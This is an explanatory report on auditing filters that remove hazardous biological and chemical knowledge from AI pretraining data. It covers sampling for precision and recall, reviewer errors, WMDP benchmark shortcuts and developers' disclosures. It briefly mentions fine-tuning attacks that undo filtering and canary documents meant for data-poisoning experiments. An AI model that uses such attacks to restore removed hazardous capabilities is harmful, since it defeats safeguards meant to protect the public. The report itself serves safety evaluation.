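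Skipping the multiplication can give a very misleading answer. *RARE* (2026) reports a check of a language model used to discard unsuitable material when building a test of search systems. Reviewers read 120 items the model had rejected and 120 it had passed. They agreed with 69 of the rejections and found 8 passed items that it should have rejected, and the paper reports a recall of 69 / (69 + 8), or 90%. That figure is correct only if the model rejects half of everything it reads. If it rejected 10%, the correctly rejected items would make up 5.75% of the collection and the missed ones 6%, so recall would be 49%.

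### Why recall needs a much larger sample

If experts read 400 removed documents and find that 40 are hazardous, the filter's precision is about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points, no matter how many documents it removed.

Experts learn little about the kept text from the same effort. About 375 million pretraining documents passed O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. Suppose experts read 3,000 of these, chosen at random, and find nothing hazardous. If the true hazardous share is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%. The experts can therefore rule out shares above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but up to about 375,000 hazardous documents could remain.

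That many misses would be more serious if the blocklist caught few hazardous documents. It removed about 34.5 million documents in total. The table shows the lowest recall consistent with the clean sample under three assumptions about how many of those documents were hazardous.

| Hazardous share of removed documents | Hazardous documents removed | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (Llama's labels) | 3.8 million | 91% |
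| 1% | 345,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 34,500 | 8% |

A narrower hazard definition makes hazardous documents rarer, so a sample of the same size gives a weaker guarantee. In the middle row, to show that recall is at least 90%, experts would have to read about 29,000 kept documents and find none hazardous. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,400 hours. If they found even one hazardous document, they would have to read more.

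Small samples also tend to make recall look too high. Webber gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. The other 3,000 are among 100,000 documents that the search didn't return. If reviewers read 100 of the returned documents and 100 of the unreturned ones, the average estimate of recall is 31%. About one time in 20, the sample of unreturned documents contains nothing relevant, and the estimate is 100%.

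Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to read fewer documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. A developer should therefore publish a range for recall, not just a single estimate. How the range is calculated also matters, because a common formula based on the normal distribution treats a sample with no misses as leaving no uncertainty about the kept text.

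### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Stratified sampling can give a developer a more precise estimate of misses from the same number of documents. The developer divides the kept text into bands by score and has experts read more documents from the bands where misses are likely. The developer then scales up the experts' findings in each band to that band's size and adds the results.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposed the method for a European Union law that requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. The law doesn't define the term, so a platform could choose whichever measure makes it look best. Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall, and their simulations show that using a classifier's scores to form the bands makes recall much more practical to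 estimate. Because people still label the sampled documents, a poor classifier makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the benefit of sampling by score band on notes from a central bank's conversations with firms, most of which weren't about wages, the topic of interest. The researchers simulated drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. If these are standard deviations, random sampling would need about six times as many paragraphs to get the same spread.

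In the invented example below, a filter has kept 100 million documents, and experts read 1,000 from each of three bands.

| Score | Kept documents | Hazardous in sample | Estimated hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 50 | 50,000 |
| Middle | 9 million | 5 | 45,000 |
| Lowest | 90 million | 0 | 0 |

The filter missed an estimated 95,000 hazardous documents. If it removed 400,000 hazardous documents, its recall is about 81%. A simple random sample of 3,000 kept documents would have contained only about three hazardous ones, too few for a useful estimate.

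However, even though all 1,000 documents sampled from the lowest band were clean, the hazardous share of that band could still be 0.3%, or 270,000 documents. Recall could then be as low as 52%. The 81% estimate assumes that low-scoring text contains almost nothing hazardous. That assumption is weakest for the documents a classifier is worst at scoring, such as a protocol written in everyday words or in another language.

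A standard rule called Neyman allocation divides the reading between bands. Each band's share is proportional to

N × √(p × (1 − p))

where *N* is the number of documents in the band and *p* is the share the developer expects to be hazardous. In the example, suppose the developer expects 5%, 0.5% and 0.01%. The lowest band should then get about half of the sample, because it is so large. If the developer instead assumes that the lowest band contains nothing hazardous, the rule gives it no documents at all, and the audit can never show that the assumption was wrong.

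*Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* applied a version of this rule to the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The researchers read 200 documents and estimated that between 91% and 93% of the collection was useful. They then read another 200 and found two in the wrong band. This estimate was easier than one in a hazard audit because nearly every document belonged to the class they were counting.

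O'Brien and colleagues' classifier never scored the 375 million documents that the blocklist passed. An auditor could treat documents with exactly one blocklist term as a separate band, or run the classifier on a random 5 million of the kept documents and group them into bands by score. The second option would take about 0.03% of the computation used to train the main model.

### The audit of the SafeLM classifier

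One published audit examined real pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classifier, now known as SafeLM, to separate safe web text from unsafe. The classifier covers harmful content in general, not just weapons. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reused it to choose documents for an experiment in which a language model added short comments about values to the training data. The researchers treated scores of 3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 5, as harmful.

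Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, then re-annotated samples of the flagged documents. It confirmed the rating for only 2.7% of 975 documents that the classifier had scored as severe, and judged 61% harmless. The false positives included website registration (WHOIS) records, safety data sheets, piracy keywords and spam written for search engines. These figures measure how often one model agreed with another, rather than how often the classifier matched expert judgement.

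| SafeLM score | Share of all documents | Result of re-annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% received a lower score |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% received a lower score |
| 5 | 1.0% | 97.3% received a lower score, and 61% scored 0 or 1 |

These results give a range for precision at the threshold of 3. Only 15% of the documents with a score of 3 stayed at 3 or above. The other two rows are less clear because a document could drop from 5 to 3 and still count as harmful. If the samples were random, weighting the rows by their share of the corpus implies that between 10% and 38% of the flagged documents were harmful by Claude's standard.

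The researchers accepted low precision because a false positive only added a comment to a harmless document. A filter with the same classifier and threshold would delete that document, so their threshold could be a poor choice for filtering.

The audit did not measure misses among the 95.3% of documents that scored below 3, because it sampled none of them, as the paper acknowledges. It found that only 3 of 1,000 documents with scores of 3 or 4 should have been rated severe, but the classifier had already flagged all 1,000. If 1% of the unflagged documents were harmful, recall would be between about 32% and 65%, and the audit does not rule this out.

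O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure their filters' errors on the real training data because labelling so much text would be very difficult. That is a good reason for not measuring recall, but a weaker one for not measuring precision, which they could have estimated well enough by labelling 400 removed documents. As a precaution, they also didn't release the removed documents, which makes it harder for anyone else to do this audit.

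Reading the errors can be as useful as counting them, because finding one may help an auditor find others like it. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system that reads chemical structures from images in papers. A chemist checked samples of its output without knowing the system's confidence in each one, and found a type of error that an automatic check had missed. A search for the same error found 20 cases among 6,320 outputs. Someone auditing a hazard filter who finds a removed WHOIS record could search all the removed text for others.

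Each corpus needs its own check because a filter's precision can change when a developer moves it to new data. In the *VERDICT* audit, precision for the less reliable of two groups of outputs was 24 percentage points higher than on the collection the researchers had used before, but a filter's precision could just as easily fall on a new corpus.

### Planted documents, second tools and known sources

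Random samples find few misses, so a developer can also plant hazardous documents in the corpus before filtering and count how many the pipeline removes. These documents should not have been used to build the filter. If the pipeline removes 190 of 200, its recall on similar documents is probably between 91% and 97%.

Planting also tests the software around the classifier, which might skip a file or cut off the end of a long document. Small failures are common in large jobs. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, parsing errors left about 15,800 of 51.4 million documents without a comment. If a pipeline skipped one file in 100, and the developer planted a document in each of 300 randomly chosen files, the chance that at least one would be in a skipped file is

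1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%.

The result applies only to the kinds of documents the developer planted. If they were all research papers, the result is weak evidence of how well the filter handles forum posts. Before training begins, the developer also has to delete any planted documents the filter missed. Such documents can easily be left in the data, as happened with *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Its training data included 60,000 marked "canary" documents, intended for experiments on data poisoning and on how models take up beliefs, not for testing a filter. The researchers dropped the experiments, but the canaries are still in the released data.

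A second tool can find misses without planted documents. Suppose a model grader reads a random sample of the corpus, including text the filter kept, and experts check everything that either tool flags. The filter finds 80 hazardous documents and the grader finds 60, with 48 found by both. The filter caught 48 of the grader's 60, or 80%. If the two tools make independent errors, the filter's recall on the whole sample is also about 80%, and the sample contains about 100 hazardous documents, including about 8 that neither tool found.

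Tools rarely make independent errors. If the sample also contained 200 hazardous documents in everyday language that both tools missed, the experts would see the same numbers, but the filter's true recall would be 27%. A second tool is more useful if it works differently from the first and its developer used different seeds. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist and classifier are a poor pair because both drew on the WMDP papers and the classifier read only what the blocklist had flagged.

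Finally, experts can list papers, theses, manuals and websites that they know are hazardous, then search the kept text for titles, web addresses and distinctive sentences. Each match is a definite miss, and it may lead to other misses from the same source. For a filter aimed at proxy knowledge, the WMDP forget papers would be an obvious starting list. The search doesn't give a recall rate, because the filter may catch well-known sources more easily than obscure ones. Finding no matches is also weak evidence that the filter worked, since the kept text may contain a summary or translation instead of the original.

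### When the audit labels are wrong

Even careful experts mislabel some documents, and hazardous documents are so rare in the kept text that a small error rate can badly distort an estimate of recall. Suppose a filter removed 34.5 million documents, of which 1% are hazardous, and kept 375 million, of which 0.01% are hazardous, so its true recall is about 90%. If reviewers recognise every hazardous document but also wrongly label 1% of harmless ones hazardous, they will estimate recall at about 15%.

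| | Truly hazardous | Estimate from the reviewers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 345,000 | 690,000 |
| Kept | 37,500 | 3.8 million |
| Recall | 90% | 15% |

Almost all of the apparent misses are reviewers' mistakes. Subtracting the expected number of mistakes doesn't help much. If the developer thought the reviewers' error rate was 0.9% when it was actually 1%, the corrected estimate would still be more than 400,000 missed documents, about eleven times the true number.

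It is better to have a second expert independently check every kept document that the first one labelled hazardous. In a sample of 3,000, that would be about 30 documents.

Reviewers can also overlook hazardous documents. If they overlook the same share of them in the removed and kept text, the estimate of recall doesn't change, because both counts shrink by the same proportion. But the documents that a filter misses may also be the hardest for people to recognise. If reviewers overlooked 20% of the hazardous documents in the removed text and 60% in the kept text, and made no other mistakes, they would estimate recall at 95% when it was actually 90%. The second expert should therefore also check some of the documents that the first one labelled harmless.

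Using a language model as the reviewer makes a large sample practical, but the model's error rate has to be measured against people's judgements. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did this for a different task, judging the quality of comments added to documents. After about 50 revisions of the prompt, the judge's agreement with human reviewers rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.55, but rerunning the same prompt could change kappa by about 0.13. A judge that inconsistent would be useless for estimating the rate of something that occurs in about one in 10,000 documents, though it could still pick out documents for experts to read.

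A disagreement between a filter and a model's labels also doesn't show which of them is wrong. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier had an error rate of 11%, but some of those errors may be mistakes in the model-generated labels it was compared with. Agreement can be misleading too if the filter learned from the model used to check it. If Llama 3.3 70B were used to check O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, for example, it would probably miss many of the mistakes that the classifier had learned from Llama's labels.

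## Showing that a deployed filter follows its definition

A developer may announce its filtering in only one sentence, such as "we removed hazardous biological knowledge from the training data". Regulators, customers and outside researchers usually can't inspect the data, so they have to judge the statement from the evidence the developer supplies. The sentence combines five claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

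| Claim | Evidence a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The definition covers the hazard | The written definition, the threats behind it, and a review by experts who looked for missing cases |
| The labels follow the definition | The labelling guide, who or what applied it, and a comparison with experts who worked from the definition |
| The tool follows the labels | Precision and recall on new documents, and audits of the removed and kept text |
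| The tool ran on all the data | Document counts before and after filtering for every source and training stage, and a log of failures |
| Later training did not restore what the filter removed | A list of all later training data, how the developer filtered it, and tests of the released model |

### Where each claim can fail

The claim about the definition has the least scientific support. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but notes that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter approves. Experts can therefore check whether a definition covers the routes to a weapon they know about, but they can't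 show that removing the text it covers would prevent unsafe capabilities.

A reviewer should find out who made the labels, because a paper's wording can make them sound more reliable than they are. Maini and colleagues say in one place that GPT-4 labelled the 10,000 training examples for their safety classifier, and in another they call the examples "expert-annotated". O'Brien and colleagues call their WMDP papers "expert-labeled", although nobody graded each paper for danger.

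Developers often report an F1 score or recall for the tool, but it covers only one of the five claims. Suppose the labels mark 80% of the documents that the definition calls hazardous, the tool catches 95% of the kind of document the labels mark and none of the rest, and it ran on 90% of the corpus. If these losses are independent, the filter catches

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of the hazardous documents, while the developer reports a recall of 95%.

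A filter can miss part of the corpus because different kinds of text go through different software. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight model whose data went through separate pipelines for web pages, code and PDF documents. A hazard filter installed only in a web pipeline would miss the PDFs, where laboratory methods are likely to appear. Beam trained on its science and engineering text about 2.1 times on average, so a similar model would train on a missed paper about twice.

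Counts for each source help a reviewer find such gaps. O'Brien and colleagues published the number of documents from each of the eight sources in their annealing data. These add up to 88,961,637, exactly 100,000 fewer than the printed total. The difference is most likely a typing error, but a reviewer who found the same mismatch in a developer's private records should ask for an explanation.

The last claim depends on whose later training it covers. A developer can filter its own fine-tuning data, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary customisation by training their finished models further on Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge didn't change, but models protected only by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, quickly lost their protection.

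Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks for up to about 17 hours on two GPUs, and they acknowledge that an attacker who can run a short attack could easily run a longer one. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. Maiwald and colleagues found that an attacker could reverse filtering at relatively low cost in the protein models they studied. A developer of an open-weight model should therefore state how much further training its claim of resistance covers, and on what data.

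### Why a low benchmark score is not enough

A filter can lower a benchmark score without following its definition. In the invented example below, three developers filter the same corpus, which contains 1,000 hazardous documents, all about biology.

| Filter | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Recall | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all biology | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | 100% | 26% |
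| Removes papers that answer the benchmark's questions | 200 | 1,800 | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| Follows the definition closely | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% | 30% |

If random guessing scores 25%, all three models seem to have learned almost none of the tested material. Ranking the filters by score would put the best one last. A reviewer needs the audits of removed and kept text to tell the filters apart, and a test of harmless specialist biology would also help.

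Resistance to fine-tuning has the same limitation. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that such resistance would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer could use that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. But a model trained without any biology would probably resist fine-tuning best. This may not matter to a reviewer assessing only whether the model is dangerous, but judging whether the filter matches its definition requires other evidence.

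High scores are ambiguous too. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All the models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, whose training data OpenAI had filtered for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The filter may have missed many documents, or OpenAI's definition may not cover troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the definition.

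### Shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions

WMDP's biology scores are also hard to interpret because of the guessable questions mentioned earlier. Always choosing the longest option yields 46%, which is higher than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored on the full test.

O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options without the questions, to find which WMDP questions are easiest to guess. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends before WMDP's release, so the model probably hadn't memorised the answers. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. One of these is about an enzyme that influenza viruses use to copy themselves, and its correct option is the longest.

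O'Brien and colleagues called these 405 the shortcut questions and the other 868 the robust questions, then compared their own models on each group.

| Filter | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist in both training stages | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist, plus the classifier in annealing | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

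(The second row is slightly inconsistent, since its scores on the two groups imply 39.3% overall. The paper also gives slightly different robust scores for the same models elsewhere.)

The blocklist alone seems to suppress more knowledge on the full test, but adding the classifier seems to suppress more on the robust questions. The difference on the robust questions is only seven answers, which could easily be due to chance. The difference on the shortcut questions is 31 answers, which accounts for the ranking on the full test. A developer who reported only the full test could therefore choose a filter mainly because of questions that models can answer without reading them.

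Filtering also lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions and by about 9 on the robust ones. If the shortcuts required no knowledge of biology, filtering should have had little effect on those scores. Some probably do require it, since a model that knows some virology can rule out implausible options without seeing the question.

The robust questions also contain some shortcuts. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 questions correctly from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 shortcut questions leaves 291 correct answers out of 868, or 33.5%. The filtered models scored only around 34% even when shown the questions, so their scores may reflect little real knowledge of the subject. This comparison is only rough, because the filtered models are much smaller than Llama 3.3 and may be worse at guessing. Their near-chance scores when they saw no options are better evidence that they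 lacked the knowledge.

The filtered models might also score lower because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving them worse at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched the blocklist. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the lower score.

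### What developers disclose

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content without giving precise details of their filters or how they judged success. Rathi and Radford wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers use basic data filtering for safety. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, from the same year, found that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often omit how much data the developer filtered.

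The table compares two research disclosures with the documentation for two released model families.

| Source | Definition | Tool | Share removed | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Knowledge tested by WMDP; list of hazardous categories redacted | Blocklist and classifier, with thresholds | 8.42% of pretraining documents; 4.96% or 9.36% of annealing documents | Blocklist precision and recall on a test set; none on the real corpus |
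| Chen and colleagues | A CBRN "constitution", not included in the post | Small fine-tuned language model, with a threshold of 0.939 | Not given | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" | CBRN filters from GPT-4o, not described | Not given | Not given |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Personal data and content that is "not safe for work"; no CBRN category named | "Automated filtering" | Not given for the safety filter | Not given for the safety filter |

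The entry for gpt-oss comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the model card for two open-weight models released in August 2025. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling reduces the amount of biology text whether or not it is hazardous, so if gpt-oss did badly on a biology test, a reviewer couldn't tell how much of the poor score was due to the filter.

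The Beam report's introduction to its safety work lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", which a reader could easily take to include weapons knowledge. The detailed section mentions only duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future training runs. Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the pathogen test. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited", because the company judges a model by how much risk it adds over similar open-weight models.

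The same report describes the filters that select high-quality text in much more detail, including how Reflection AI trained them and how much text each step removed. For English web pages, the quality classifier reduced 14.9 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. The language model that labelled the classifier's training data agreed with human labels on a small set of pages, with a kappa of 0.82. Similar figures for the safety filter would fill most of the gaps in the table.

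Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies hide the details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. Those are understandable reasons not to list every data source, but weaker reasons to withhold a filter's precision, which reveals very little about where the text came from.

### Checking criteria that stay secret

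A detailed list of hazardous categories could direct an attacker to the most useful subjects, so the case for keeping it secret is stronger. But readers of O'Brien and colleagues' redacted prompt can't check how many categories the list has or whether it omits an important hazard.

Criteria for ordinary harmful content are easier to publish than criteria for hazardous knowledge. Maini and colleagues printed their 0-to-5 safety rubric in full, so anyone can test it on their own documents. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how other researchers used the rubric's levels with a different model, Qwen 3 8B, to score training data.

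For secret criteria, an outside auditor could do similar tests under a confidentiality agreement:

1. Before the audit, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the full prompt. This is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one character of the prompt would change it.
2. The auditor confirms that the prompt matches the hash, then compares its categories with the hazard definition and notes any that are missing or too broad.
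3. The auditor chooses test documents without showing them to the developer first. For each category, these include hazardous documents and harmless ones that closely resemble them.
4. Working on the developer's secure computers, the auditor runs the prompt on these documents, then deletes one category at a time to see whether the answers change.
5. The auditor checks the processing logs to confirm that the developer used this prompt to produce the labels or filter the corpus.
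6. The auditor publishes the number of errors and an overall judgement, but keeps the categories and documents secret.

The developer should add a long random string to the prompt before calculating the hash and share the string only with the auditor. Otherwise, someone could guess lists and check each one against the published hash.

An audit like this still requires trust in the auditor. The published report should state who paid for the work, who chose the documents and whether the developer could block publication. It should also give enough detail for readers to judge the sample. Specific counts, such as "the prompt flagged 88 of 100 hazardous documents and 21 of 100 harmless ones", are much stronger evidence than "the auditor found no serious problems".

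### Report cards and legal documentation

Maini and colleagues propose that every released dataset come with a Data Safety Report Card. The card would give the dataset's safety score and how often it contains harmful text in several categories from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. A standard card would make datasets easier to compare, and a developer could fill one out for a private corpus without releasing any text.

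The card's figures can only be as accurate as the tool that produces them. The SafeLM classifier that Maini and colleagues built flagged many harmless pages in the audit described earlier, so a card based on its scores could greatly exaggerate the amount of severe content. A classifier that missed every protocol written in Russian would make the corpus look cleaner than it is. If the developer used the same classifier to filter the corpus and produce the card, the card would show almost nothing above the threshold, however much the filter had missed. A card for a hazard filter should therefore include error rates from an expert audit and figures from before and after filtering.

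The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including how they curated their training data, for example by filtering. Regulators can request this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance. For the most capable models, it lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure and asks developers to report on their safety measures to the AI Office. Neither document sets a minimum precision or recall for filters, so a developer could describe a filter without showing that it works.

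### When old evidence stops applying

Evidence about a filter applies to a particular definition, tool and corpus. If the developer changes one of them, some of the evidence goes out of date.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New definition | Labels and all error rates based on them | Relabel the affected documents, retrain the tool and repeat the audit |
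| New grader or prompt | Agreement between the grader and experts | Regrade a fixed set of expert-labelled documents |
| New threshold | Precision, recall and share removed | Recalculate them from stored scores, with more expert labels near the new threshold |
| New corpus | Precision, recall and share removed | Draw and label new samples |
| Further training | Tests of the earlier model | Check the new training data and test the model again |

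OpenAI, for example, reused its GPT-4o filters on a new corpus, the gpt-oss training data, which focused on science, coding and general knowledge. If that corpus contained a larger share of biology papers than GPT-4o's data, more documents would have fallen near the boundary, and error rates from the earlier corpus would be a poor guide to the filters' error rates on the new one.

A new definition can be harder to notice, because the old tool continues to run. As OpenAI explains, a traditional classifier has to be retrained when its policy changes. Suppose a developer audits a filter in January and finds a recall of 95%. In March, the developer extends the definition to cover toxins but doesn't retrain the classifier. If toxins account for a fifth of the hazardous documents under the new definition and the old classifier catches none of them, recall is now

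0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

or 76%. A model card published in May could give the new definition and the January audit, both accurately, and still mislead its readers.

To prevent this, the developer can keep a version record for every released model. It should specify the exact definition, labelling guide, prompt, tool, threshold and corpus, and the date of each test. O'Brien and colleagues' list of released models is a good start, because it records which filter they used in each training stage. They also released checkpoints from before annealing, so other researchers can test the models' knowledge before that later stage of training.

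Software should create the record automatically while the filter runs. For instance, a saved copy of the settings would show whether O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist required two or three matching terms, which their paper leaves unclear.
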